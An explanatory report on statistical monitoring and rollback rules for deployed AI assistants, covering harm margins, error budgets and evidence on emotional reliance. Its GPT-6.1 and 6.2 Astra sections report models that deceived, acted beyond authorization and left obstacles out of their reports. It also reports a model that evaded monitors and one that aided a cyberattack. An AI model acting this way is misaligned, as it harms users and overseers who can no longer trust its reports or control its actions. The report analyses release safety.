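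Spotify applies this method to changes in its music app. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg, 2024) describes the company's decision rule, which recommends a release only if every *guardrail metric* passes a non-inferiority test. Spotify also tests separately for deterioration and for faults in the experiment itself.

A change must pass every guardrail, so adding guardrails does not make a harmful change easier to release, and the company need not make each test stricter. But adding guardrails does make a good change more likely to be blocked. If a harmless version has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent guardrails, it has only an 11% chance of passing all ten. To bring the overall chance back to 80%, each test needs enough data to give a harmless version a 98% chance of passing.

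### A fall that was "not statistically significant"

OpenAI's July 2026 release of new voice models shows why the choice of test matters. The *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) compares GPT-Live-1 with the model behind OpenAI's existing voice mode. On difficult prompts taken from real users' recordings, the emotional reliance score fell from 0.88 to 0.82. OpenAI called this a "slight regression" and reported that it was not statistically significant.

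If the score is the share of acceptable replies, failures rose from 12% to 18%, or by half. The card does not give the number of prompts, which determines how much the lack of significance means. To have an 80% chance of detecting such a fall at the usual 5% level, a company needs about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.88 × 0.12 + 0.82 × 0.18) / 0.06² ≈ 550

prompts per model. With 200 per model, the 95% interval would run from an improvement of 1 point to a fall of 13. The result would then be consistent with no deterioration, but also with failures more than doubling.

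A 6-point fall becomes significant at around 270 prompts per model in an ordinary test that treats the two sets of replies as independent. OpenAI's result was not significant, so if it used such a test, it had fewer prompts than that and no better than an even chance of detecting a fall of this size. If both models answered the same prompts, a test that compares their replies prompt by prompt could reach significance with fewer.

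The fall is more worrying because OpenAI built the prompt set around cases that the existing voice models handled imperfectly, which should favor the new model. But the card makes 12 comparisons on these prompts (two pairs of models in six categories), so one fall of this size is more likely to be chance. The smaller GPT-Live-1 mini scored 0.78 for emotional reliance, the same as its predecessor.

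GPT-Live-1's score for emotional reliance rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts, which OpenAI generated from its policies to cover difficult cases. OpenAI regards synthetic prompts and real conversations as complementary tests. Synthetic prompts test clear, deliberately constructed risks, while real conversations are often more ambiguous, have longer histories and include persistent attempts to steer the model. Emotional reliance develops over long, ambiguous conversations, so the improvement on synthetic prompts offers little reassurance about the fall in real conversations.

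Withholding GPT-Live-1 would also have deprived users of safety improvements. On the real prompts, failures fell from 11% to 4% for self-harm and from 26% to 3% for illicit behavior.

A harm margin would have made the decision clearer. With a margin of 5 points, the model would have failed the non-inferiority test because the observed fall was larger than that. OpenAI would have needed about 660 prompts per model to give a new model exactly as good as the old one an 80% chance of passing.

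The cost-ratio rule depends on the probability that the true fall exceeds the margin. Suppose there were 200 prompts per model, and past experience suggests most new versions score within about 4 points of the old one (the changes follow a bell curve around zero with a standard deviation of 4). The probability of a fall of more than 5 points is then about 27%. That probability would justify withholding the model if a missed harm is four times as bad as a needless delay, but not if the two are equally bad.

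## Decide which alarm leads to which action, up to rollback

A team can use cost ratios and harm margins to determine how much evidence justifies a rollback. Most alarms never produce that much evidence, and many faults have a less disruptive remedy, so a company also has to decide in advance when to use its milder responses.

### A ladder of responses

The table lists seven proposed responses for the invented service, from weakest to strongest. The deadlines are judgments, and a company with fewer staff or slower software would need longer ones.

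| Response | Evidence needed | Who decides | Time limit | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the data | Any alarm | Analyst on duty | 4 hours | The grader or the mix of requests explains the alarm, or the change looks real |
| Investigate | The change survives the check | Analyst on duty | 2 working days | The analyst finds the cause, or records the failure and sets a date to look again |
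| Freeze the rollout | A harmful change is plausible | Release manager or an automatic rule | 7 days, or longer for slow harms | The new version passes the harm margin, or a stronger response follows |
| Patch the system prompt or settings | Tests trace the fault to something staff can edit | Engineering lead and a safety reviewer | 24 hours to test the patch | Patched replies are better, with no loss on harmful or harmless requests |
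| Roll back for some users | Harm is likely in one group, or staff need a comparison | Safety manager | 24 hours | The comparison shows which version is better |
| Roll back for all | The worsening clearly exceeds the harm margin, or the probability of harm passes the cost-ratio cutoff | Safety manager, without the product team's consent | 24 hours | A corrected version passes the harm margin |
| Withdraw the model or feature | The harm is grave and no available version avoids it | Chief executive or a named deputy | Same day | Independent reviewers accept new evidence of safety |

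A team can skip steps when the evidence is strong enough. Every deadline also needs a default action. If a freeze expires without a decision, the team should return users who already have the new version to the old one, because otherwise they could stay on a suspect version indefinitely.

The data check comes first because graders cause many apparent changes, but finding a grader error does not rule out a real change in the model. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2 reports that one of the new models scored worse than its predecessor at resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. OpenAI investigated and attributed some of the errors to the grader and the rest to what appeared to be a real regression on requests about illicit activity.

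A freeze needs the least evidence of any response that affects users, since nobody loses a version they already have. Suppose a needless rollback counts as 1 unit of harm, a needless freeze as 0.05, and a missed harmful version as 4. When 10% of users have the new version, a freeze protects the other 90%, so it prevents 4 × 0.9 = 3.6 units of harm. By the cost-ratio rule, a freeze is then worthwhile if the probability of harm is above 0.05/(0.05 + 3.6), or 1.4%. When 90% of users have the version, a freeze protects only 10% and the cutoff rises to 11%, so a freeze is more useful when the rollout is slow.

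Companies also freeze work before a launch. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements because it "cannot rule out" that its upcoming model had critical hacking abilities. Pausing without proof of danger is reasonable when the pause causes little disruption and the possible harm is large.

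Patches are fast and leave the rest of the new version in place. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a fault that OpenAI corrected before launch. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, received an early variant with the separate safety classifiers switched off, and the model rarely refused requests in a test about evading biosecurity screening. SecureBio delivered its preliminary findings on October 30, and OpenAI supplied updated configurations on November 6, including one that refused every request in the test. Variants with the full production safeguards had refused throughout, so a metric based only on what users received would have missed the fault. A company with several layers of protection has to test each one separately.

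A patch can also do damage, as Anthropic's instruction to Claude Code to write less did in April 2026. So the engineering lead and a safety reviewer decide together, and the team tests the patch on both harmful and harmless requests.

Rollback can fail. *Governed Capability Evolution* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of upgrading the skills of simulated robots. Installing each new version directly gave a task success rate of 72.9%, but unsafe activations reached 60% by the last of six rounds. A staged process with checks, monitoring and rollback had no unsafe activations and a success rate of 67.4%, but rollback succeeded in only 79.8% of the cases in which a skill's behavior drifted after activation. Chat assistants differ from robot arms, but they too can accumulate memories and connections to other software that an older version does not handle properly, so a company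 should rehearse a rollback before it needs one.

Qin and colleagues also ran new versions in "shadow" mode, where they process live inputs without controlling the system. This revealed 40% of the regressions that isolated testing had missed. An AI company can do the same by having a new model draft replies that no user sees. These replies can reveal unnecessary refusals, but not how users respond over weeks.

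To withdraw a model, a company needs the technical means to switch it off. According to an article on Rep. Ted Lieu's website, the AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026, would make AI companies keep a working means of switching off, suspending or throttling (slowing down) any model they run. Throttling would be useful in less extreme cases, because a company could limit a faulty feature without cutting off everyone who uses the assistant.

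### Automatic rules and human decisions

An automatic rule makes sense when it is clear which direction of change in the metric is harmful, staff can easily reverse the action, and waiting for a person would do more harm than an occasional mistake. Freezing a rollout usually meets these conditions and is especially useful at weekends, when fewer people are watching. A full rollback meets them less often, because a needless rollback disrupts users much more than a needless freeze.

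Automatic rules should only be able to make the service more cautious. After a rollback, the metric returns to normal because users no longer have the faulty version, even if nobody has fixed it. If software could resume the rollout when the metric recovered, it might launch the same faulty version again. A person should decide when to resume, based on new tests.

An alarm also needs separate limits for starting and clearing. Suppose a fault in the invented service raises its true refusal rate to 2.33%, the upper limit of its original control chart. About half of the daily readings will be above the limit, so an alarm with a single limit would switch on or off about every other day. If the alarm clears only when a daily reading falls below 2.11%, it will last an average of 44 days while the fault continues. Once staff fix the fault and the true rate returns to 2.0%, 84% of daily readings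 will be below 2.11%, so the alarm will usually clear the next day.

Persistence rules, which require several high readings, suit small changes, but a large jump, such as one to 8% refusals, should not require a second day of readings.

### Error budgets and burn rates

Google's site reliability engineers use *error budgets* to decide how urgently to respond to service failures. If a service aims to handle 99.9% of requests successfully over 30 days, its error budget is the 0.1% that can fail. The *burn rate* is how fast the service is using that budget. A burn rate of 1 uses it up in 30 days, and a burn rate of 10 uses it up in three. Under the usual policy, a team that has used up its budget stops releasing new features until the service recovers.

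In a 2018 handbook, Google's engineers recommended calling someone immediately if the burn rate exceeds 14.4 over an hour or 6 over six hours, and opening a routine ticket if it exceeds 1 over three days. To make an alert stop soon after a fault ends, they also required the burn rate to exceed the same limit over a much shorter window, such as the last five minutes of the hour.

Refusals need a different calculation from outages because the invented service refuses 2.0% of harmless requests even when nothing is wrong. If the budget were 2.2% of all harmless requests, ordinary refusals would use 91% of it, and the burn rate would not reach 14.4 until the model refused 32% of requests. The service should count only refusals above the baseline. With the harm margin of 0.2 percentage points, the budget for the graded sample is 0.002 × 100,000 × 30, or 6,000 extra refusals in 30 days, and

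burn rate = (refusal rate − 2.0%) / 0.2 percentage points

The table applies Google's limits to this budget.

| Window | Burn rate | Average refusal rate | Extra refusals in the sample | Share of budget used | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 14.4 | 4.88% | 120 | 2% | Call the person on duty |
| 6 hours | 6 | 3.2% | 300 | 5% | Call the person on duty |
| 3 days | 1 | 2.2% | 600 | 10% | Investigate during working hours |

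Suppose a broken filter raises refusals to 8%. The burn rate is (8 − 2)/0.2, or 30, which would use up the month's budget in a day. The sample collects about 250 extra refusals an hour, so the one-hour alert sounds after 29 minutes. A daily control chart would show nothing until the day ended. If refusals instead rise to 2.4%, the burn rate is 2, the three-day alert sounds after 36 hours, and the budget lasts 15 days. These times assume that the grader labels responses as they arrive and that the team adjusts for the time of day and the weekly cycle.

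Days below 2.0% have to offset days above it. If the team counted only the high days, ordinary variation with a standard deviation of 0.11 points would use about 22% of the budget every month.

A budget suits harms that are frequent, similar and easy to recover from. No company could justify a monthly budget for responses that encourage suicide. Like any overall average, a budget can also hide harm to a small group.

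### Grave single events

Some events should go the same day to a person with the authority to act, whatever the charts show. The invented service could list them in advance, as drug regulators do with designated medical events. Besides encouragement of suicide, the list might include break-ins to other organizations' computers and usable help with a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

In one such event in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model, which the company has not named, played a key role in a cyberattack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI has since deactivated the model. One attack this serious was enough to justify acting without waiting for a second to establish a rate.

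For the invented service, the safety manager on duty would read the conversation within an hour and could freeze a rollout or switch off a feature without approval. Staff would then run the conversation 100 times on each of the current and previous versions. If the current version never repeats the behavior, its true rate in that conversation could still be as high as 3%, with 95% confidence, so failing to reproduce it is weak reassurance. If both versions repeat it equally often, a rollback would not help, and staff should patch both or withdraw the feature.

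### Refusal rate: act within days

Under the proposed refusal rule, the service compares the new version with a holdback group by grading 50,000 responses to harmless requests from each every day. It also charts its overall refusal rate after removing the weekly cycle. The adjusted rate has a standard deviation of about 0.06 percentage points, so the three-sigma limits are 1.82% and 2.18%.

The harm margin is 0.2 percentage points, or one extra refusal per 500 harmless requests. The team decides after one, three and seven days, using a 98.3% interval each time to keep the total error rate across the three decisions at or below 5%.

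| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The overall rate is outside 1.82% to 2.18%, or a CUSUM alarms | Check the data that day, then investigate |
| The interval for the difference between versions is entirely above zero | Freeze the rollout |
| The new version's burn rate exceeds 14.4 for an hour, but the holdback group's does not | Freeze automatically, and have the safety manager decide on a rollback within four hours |
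| The difference is at least 0.42 points after one day, 0.33 after three or 0.28 after seven | Roll back within 24 hours |
| The interval is entirely below 0.2 points at one of the scheduled decisions | Resume the rollout |
| The overall rate falls below 1.82% | Test harmful requests that day, and freeze if the replies have worsened |

At the rollback limits, the whole interval is above the harm margin. The figures allow only for sampling error, and repeated use by the same people would raise them slightly. A version that has not changed the refusal rate will usually pass after three days.

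The metric alone can justify this rollback because refusing a harmless request is itself the harm, so the team does not need to wait for evidence of later effects on users. The one exception is when a new version refuses more harmless requests but is much safer on harmful ones, as Claude Fable 5.1 was with its consumer system prompt. In that case, the safety manager should try a patch before a rollback and record the reason. Without this exception, the rule would favor models that answer everything.

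### Drift: investigate only

To measure drift, the invented service could ask its model the same 200 questions every day, 50 times each, and compare the answers with a reference run. If every question has two equally likely answers and nothing has changed, the total variation distance again averages about 0.08. The three-sigma limit for the average over all the questions is then about 0.093. The mix of user requests does not affect this score because the team writes the questions.

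Now suppose the score rises to 0.10 because the distance rose from 0.08 to 0.48 on ten questions and stayed the same on the other 190. The change may be harmless if those ten questions are about music, but it could be dangerous if they ask whether certain symptoms need a doctor. The score is the same in both cases, so no score can justify a rollback on its own.

An analyst should therefore have two working days to rank the questions by how much their answers changed, read examples from both versions, and classify each change as harmful, neutral or beneficial. If the analyst finds a harmful change, the release manager can freeze the rollout based on those examples. The team then measures the specific behavior, such as advising users not to see a doctor, and can set a harm margin and a rollback limit for that metric.

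Drift on a day without a release deserves a faster response than drift after one, because staff expect a new version to answer differently. An unexplained change may come from an edited prompt, a routing error or an outside supplier's update. The team should also compare each version with a fixed reference from, say, a year ago, because small changes can add up to a large one without any of them triggering an alarm.

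### Dependency: judge over weeks

For emotional reliance, the proposal is to hold the rollout at half of users for six weeks and compare 5 million people on each version. The harm margin is 0.015 percentage points, a tenth of the baseline. An increase of that size would mean 1,500 more reliant people if everyone had the new version.

Suppose the new version gradually raises true reliance among its users from 0.15% to 0.18% over six weeks. With the grader's 80% recall and 99.9% specificity, the corrected estimates would average as follows, again with 98.3% intervals.

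| Week | Difference, in percentage points | Interval | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.010 | 0.001 to 0.019 | Freeze the rollout at half of users |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.011 to 0.029 | Keep the freeze, review flagged users and test a patch |
| 6 | 0.030 | 0.021 to 0.039 | Begin a gradual rollback unless the patch works |

Chance could easily delay the freeze until week 4, because the lower end of the interval is barely above zero in week 2. The larger risk is that the grader makes more errors on the new version, which could produce the same difference without any change in reliance.

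Human reviewers can distinguish these explanations. By week 6, the grader's precision on the new version should be about 59% if the rise is real and about 49% if it comes from grader error, compared with 55% on the old version. Reviewing 400 flagged users from each version would usually be enough to tell which explanation is right. At five minutes per user, the review would take 67 of the analysts' 90 hours a week, leaving little time for anything else.

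Even when the difference clearly exceeds the margin, the service should avoid withdrawing the model overnight, given the distress that followed abrupt changes at Replika. Staff should first try to fix the behavior by changing the system prompt, for instance to have the assistant encourage contact with friends. If that fails, they can give users notice and move them back to the old version in stages, starting with those who have used the new version least. Evidence of grave harm would override this schedule.

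Six weeks is a long time in this industry. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra 11 weeks later. It had planned another model in between. A company that replaces its model every month would need to keep some users a version behind for longer, which would also delay their access to safety improvements.

### Three methods on the same data

The table compares the tiered rules with a control chart and with user reports. In the refusal example, half the users get a version that refuses 2.5% of harmless requests instead of 2.0%. The drift example uses the ten questions about doctors and the 40 complaints described earlier, and the dependency example uses the six-week rise.

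| Problem | Control chart | User reports | Tiered rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals rise to 2.5% on the new version | The overall rate rises to 2.25% and probably alarms on day one | The reporting ratio is only about 1.25, so it never reaches 2 | Probably rolls back after one day, and almost certainly after three |
| Drift score rises to 0.10 | Alarms on day one, without showing whether users are at risk | The ratio of 3.0 is a signal, but only after 40 users complain | Starts an investigation that can find the harm before many users complain |
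| Reliance rises to 0.18% on the new version | A CUSUM takes about six months | MaxSPRT takes six months or more | Freezes in week 2 or 4 and exceeds the margin in week 6 |

The dependency chart is slow because the overall flagged share rises by only 0.012 points. The six-month estimate assumes this share normally varies by 0.02 points from week to week, for example because of news events or small changes in the grader. Comparing the two versions over the same weeks, as the tiered rule does, removes most of this variation.

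The tiered rule does best in these examples mainly because it has a comparison group. Without one, it would depend on the same chart and reports as the other methods. It would also have missed the harmful medical advice if the test set had contained no such questions, though users could still have reported it.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI faced a related decision in September 2026 about GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had not yet released. The model was due in October, and Gangwar reports that it was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at handling tasks without human help. On September 28, OpenAI confirmed a Wall Street Journal report that it would not release the model. The confirmation came a day before the company's annual developer conference, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Cancels New Model Release Over Safety Concerns* (2026).

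OpenAI said its newest model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. It was also willing to go beyond what people had asked it to do without checking with them first.

Both faults appear to be regressions from the model's predecessor. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra had described Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorized scope. Astra also received about half as many flags as Sol for more serious misaligned behavior in a simulation of internal coding tasks.

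The new model was expected to work more independently, which made these faults more serious, because a user who isn't supervising each step may discover a false report or an unauthorized action much later or never. Greater independence therefore raised both the value of releasing the model and the harm it could do. Canceling the release was also less disruptive than a rollback would have been, because no customer had begun to rely on the new model and GPT-6 Astra was still available.

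OpenAI does not always cancel a release when one safety measure worsens. It released GPT-6 Astra even though, by its own account, the model's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's, and the model could sometimes evade the company's monitors when tests instructed it to. Outsiders would need to know how the company weighs such results to predict which regressions will stop a release.

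The public statements gave no scores, no required level for deception or unauthorized actions, and no account of how much the capability gains counted. The phrase "didn't quite" suggests a narrow failure, but nobody outside the company can check this.

In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford called the decision "great news" but argued that such choices should not depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez noted that OpenAI had not publicly defined what it means to stay within scope and authorization, and warned that training a model to do better on the tests that revealed a problem may not fix the problem's cause. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, compared releasing the model to selling a car whose brakes sometimes fail, but pointed out that the published information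 did not show how likely this model was to cause harm. Denis Newman-Griffis of the University of Sheffield welcomed the decision as a small step and called for enforceable government rules.

Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes OpenAI's findings that the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but more often left out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This resembles the dishonesty that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. The problem may have been milder in the newer model, or OpenAI may judge omissions less strictly than other deception. Readers could tell which explanation is right if OpenAI had published its threshold.

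### When a rollback will not help

The earlier version is sometimes no safer, as OpenAI found with GPT-4o. Rolling back GPT-6 Astra in September would have been a harder decision because the obvious replacement, GPT-5.6 Sol, was less resistant to jailbreaks and, according to Fortune, was involved in the Hugging Face breach.

A version that was acceptable a year ago may also be more dangerous now, because attackers have had time to find its weaknesses. The hypothetical service should run its current safety tests on the fallback version every month and keep at least two older versions ready. If no older version is acceptable, it can patch the current model, send certain conversations to a different model, switch off a feature such as memory, or restrict access for the people most at risk. If the remaining harm is severe, it should withdraw the model even if it has no replacement.

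Rolling back the model also fails when the fault is outside the model. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, sort failures into four levels: technical components, the loop in which a system selects tools and checks its work, an AI agent's behavior, and the network of agents and people around it. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. Restoring an older model would leave the outdated procedure in place.

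Engineers can locate such faults by changing one component at a time. Suppose the assistant gives outdated dosing advice in 6% of test conversations after the company updates both the model and the document index. If restoring only the old model leaves the rate at 6%, but restoring only the old index lowers it to 1%, the index is the likely cause. The company should then roll back the index and keep the new model. To run this test, it needs a record of which model, prompt, filters, tools and documents were in use at any time.

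Sometimes an alarm goes off because people are asking different questions, perhaps because of a news event, even though the company has changed nothing. A rollback would not help here either. If the new questions expose a dangerous weakness, staff need to patch it. Otherwise, the team can close the alarm and adjust the baseline.

After any of these repairs, the team has to test the service again. Pan and colleagues stress that evidence about reliability expires when the model, documents or tools change. In the invented service, the team starts a new comparison between the patched version and the holdback group, and data collected before the patch no longer counts toward passing the harm margin.

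## Check the threshold against actual harm to users

The six-week rule for emotional reliance would move millions of people back to an older version because a grader had flagged more of them. This is defensible only if flagged users are worse off than others and a version that produces fewer flags leaves people better off. The flagged share is a *surrogate*, a quick measure that stands in for the slower outcome that matters, such as depression or the loss of friends. It is much easier to show that flagged users are worse off than to show that reducing the flags would help them, and confusing the two in medicine has led to deaths.

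### The CAST trial

People who have frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die than other heart attack patients. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppress the extra beats, expecting this to prevent deaths. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) tested whether it did. Its investigators first tried the drugs on all the participants, then randomly assigned only those whose extra beats had largely stopped to either a drug or a placebo.

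The drugs had suppressed extra heartbeats, the surrogate measure, in everyone the investigators randomized. But Debra Echt and colleagues reported in 1991 that 63 of the 755 people assigned to encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 assigned to a placebo (3.5%), over an average of ten months. The drugs probably caused fatal heart rhythms. Extra beats did predict death, but suppressing them with these drugs made death more likely. Similarly, a system prompt that makes an assistant colder might lower the share of flagged users but leave the loneliest of them with nobody to talk to.

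Statisticians therefore prefer to validate a surrogate across many trials. For each trial they estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate and its effect on the outcome, then fit a line:

effect on outcome = a + b × effect on surrogate

The surrogate is useful if the slope b is clear and the trials lie close to the line. In 2006 Tomasz Burzykowski and Marc Buyse proposed calculating the *surrogate threshold effect*, the smallest change in the surrogate that predicts, with 95% confidence, some change in the outcome. An AI company could count each release that has a holdback group as a trial. It would need to track users' well-being across a dozen or more releases, and no company appears to have published such an analysis. Until one does, evidence on dependency has to come from separate studies of individuals and of changes to models.

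### Do people who rely on AI do worse?

The best-known source on this question is *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), which reports a study by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Participants had to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 of the 2,539 who joined completed the study. Questionnaires measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence and problematic use. The tenth of participants who used ChatGPT longest ended the month with less social contact and more dependence and problematic use than other participants.

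Although the study was a randomized trial, this result is only a correlation, because participants chose how long to use the chatbot. On average, participants became less lonely and socialized less over the month. Since no group went without ChatGPT, the study cannot show whether ChatGPT caused either change. The researchers first measured dependence after a week of use, so they would have missed any earlier changes in it.

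In a companion analysis of ordinary ChatGPT use, Phang and colleagues ran 25 automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as loneliness, affection and pet names. Among about 6,000 heavy users of the voice mode, most almost never triggered a typical classifier, while a few triggered it in more than half of their conversations. Among around 400 people who had also answered a survey, those who considered ChatGPT a friend triggered the classifiers more often. This supports using the classifiers to measure attachment, but it does not show that attachment harmed these people. Phang and colleagues also could not tell whether changes in individual users came from the model or from events in their lives.

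Longer studies have not settled the question. *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, an app for talking to invented characters, and reached 439 of them again about a year later. People who were heavily engaged at the start tended to remain so, and those who were heavily engaged at the end reported lower well-being and less time with other people. But engagement at the start had no significant direct link with well-being a year later. The link was entirely indirect, through engagement at follow-up, which the researchers measured in the same survey as well-being, so unhappy people may have been using the app more by then. The indirect effect was also very small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations, and 63% of the original participants had dropped out.

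Other findings are equally mixed. *Chatbot Companionship* (2024) found no significant direct relationship between how long companion users' sessions lasted and how lonely the users were. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) describes a study in which users reported emotional support, but a comparison over time found that people who used companions expressed distress more often.

Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) graded 1.5 million Claude conversations from December 2025 for "disempowerment", which occurs when an assistant distorts a user's beliefs or value judgments, or leads the user to act against their own values. A severe risk of distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, and signs that users had actually adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%. In another 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values, for instance by sending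 a message Claude had drafted that they later regretted. These figures are probably minimums, since users who regret following the assistant's advice may never return to the conversation to say so.

When a conversation carried at least a moderate risk of disempowerment, actual harm was more common if the user seemed attached to the assistant or dependent on it. A reliance metric needs this kind of association with harm. However, the same model judged both the attachment and the harm from the same transcript, so one misreading could produce both labels. The check against human judgment was also loose. More than 95% of the model's grades came within one level of the human grade on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A grader that always answered "mild" would come within one level on every conversation except those humans rated severe.

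Sharma and colleagues also examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with a moderate or severe risk of disempowerment, and to those in which they had adopted false beliefs. They did so much less often than average when they had acted against their values and often regretted it. A company that checked its metric against user ratings would count some of the most serious cases as successes.

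### Does changing the model change the harm?

To answer this, researchers have to assign people to different versions of a model. The OpenAI–MIT study assigned participants to text only, an engaging voice or a more neutral voice, and to personal tasks, practical tasks or no set task. The revised version of *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effects of these assignments. An earlier analysis had linked the voices to less loneliness and dependence, but only after adjusting for how long people used the chatbot. Participants chose their usage after being assigned a version, so the adjustment could have undone the balance that randomization creates.

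A larger trial came closer to testing the surrogate. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activations of an open model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less inclined to act like a friend. They assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one of five versions every weekday for four weeks. Compared with the colder versions, the friendlier ones raised participants' sadness at parting from the model by 6 points on a 100-point scale. The friendlier versions had no detectable effect on social health or on emotional health, where the difference was 0.00 standard deviations (95% interval −0.05 to 0.05).

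The trial therefore changed attachment without changing average well-being, which counts against attachment as a surrogate. But an average can hide severe harm to a few people. Kirk and colleagues estimated that for every 23 people given a friendlier version instead of a colder one, one more person came to want the model more while liking it less, a pattern they associate with dependency. If all the harm fell on these additional people, each could have lost about 1.2 standard deviations of emotional health (23 × 0.05) without moving the average outside the interval. Four weeks of short conversations may also be too little for the harm to develop.

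In one trial, sycophantic AI slightly lowered people's satisfaction with their real-world social interactions. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,364 people over three weeks, most of whom discussed personal matters with an assigned AI every other day. Those with a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for those with a neutral one. They spent no less time with other people, so the loss of human contact that Zhang and colleagues propose as an explanation did not appear within three weeks. The researchers had registered satisfaction as an exploratory measure, and the result needs to be replicated.

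Some trials have found benefits. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites experiments in which AI companions temporarily relieved loneliness, and a six-week study in which students assigned a wellness app improved more than those without it. It also cites a study in which texting a chatbot every day reduced loneliness less than texting a randomly chosen fellow participant. A company that treats every emotional conversation as harmful could take away something that helps users, though perhaps less than talking to a person would.

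### Refusals and drift

Refusals of harmless requests need much less validation, since the refusal is the harm. The main uncertainty is how much harm each one does. Someone who rephrases the question and gets an answer loses only a minute, while someone who gives up may go without help they needed. A team can measure part of this from conversations. If 60% of refused users in the invented service get an answer on a second attempt, 200 extra refusals leave 80 people without an answer.

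Dangerous answers to harmful requests are harder to connect to outcomes. The damage happens outside the conversation, the company may never hear of it, and the user might have found the same information without the assistant. Researchers can give volunteers a harmless task that requires similar skills and compare the results of those who have the model with those who do not. Without such a study, the company has to rely on experts to judge what an answer would make possible. Their judgment is still a sound basis for acting on grave harms, since it would be indefensible to wait for victims in order to validate a metric.

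For drift, a general link to harm is missing, since a large score can be harmless and a small one can hide damage. Dolin and colleagues recommend keeping two questions apart when monitoring medical prediction models. The team tests whether the data have changed, and then whether performance has fallen by more than a tolerance τ that it set in advance:

M₀ − M₁ > τ

Here M₀ and M₁ are the model's performance before and after the change. A hospital can calculate them once it knows the patients' diagnoses, although Dolin and colleagues warn that such information is often late, costly or unavailable. A chatbot's drift score has no equivalent of a diagnosis to check it against.

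The table gives the strongest response that each metric can justify without other evidence.

| Metric | Evidence of a link to harm | Strongest response on this evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals of harmless requests | Direct, though severity varies | Rollback when the rise exceeds the harm margin |
| Dangerous answers to harmful requests | Expert judgment and, in some areas, tests with volunteers | Rollback, because the possible harm is grave |
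| Flattering replies | One trial found a small loss of social satisfaction | Freeze or patch; rollback if the replies endanger users |
| Users flagged as emotionally reliant | Mostly correlations; the largest trial found more attachment but no average loss of health | Freeze, patch and follow up users |
| Drift score | No general link | Investigation |

The proposed rollback for reliance in week 6 therefore goes beyond the evidence on health. A company can still adopt it as a precaution, or because it considers dependence on a product a harm in itself. It should say which reason it has, since a critic would respond to each differently.

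Weak evidence can justify a mild response. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, OpenAI's safety researchers got the idea of suggesting breaks to people in very long sessions from the 981-person study. Some employees thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough, and the company did not take up the idea until months later. Their criticism of the study was reasonable, but a break reminder is a minor interruption and easy to remove, so a correlation was probably enough to justify trying one.

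### Replay past incidents

Even a metric with a proven link to harm is of little use if its alarm comes too late. An operator can estimate the timing by *backtesting*, or running the rule on old data one day at a time to see when it would have fired. The *lead time* is the time between that alarm and the date people actually acted.

Studies of the painkiller rofecoxib, sold as Vioxx, show how to make this estimate. Merck withdrew the drug on September 30, 2004, after a trial found that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Peter Jüni and colleagues (2004) then combined the earlier trials in chronological order. In the combined data up to the end of 2000, people taking rofecoxib had 2.3 times as many heart attacks as those in comparison groups, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.2 to 4.3. On that evidence, the lead time was three years and nine months.

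Joseph Ross and colleagues (2009) used only placebo-controlled trials and counted a wider range of events: clots, strokes and deaths as well as heart attacks. Their result reached the 5% significance level in June 2001, which gives a lead time of about three years and three months. Requiring significance at the 2% level would have delayed the result until April 2002 and shortened the lead time by about ten months. The estimated lead time depends on choices that someone working in 2001 would have had to make without knowing the answer.

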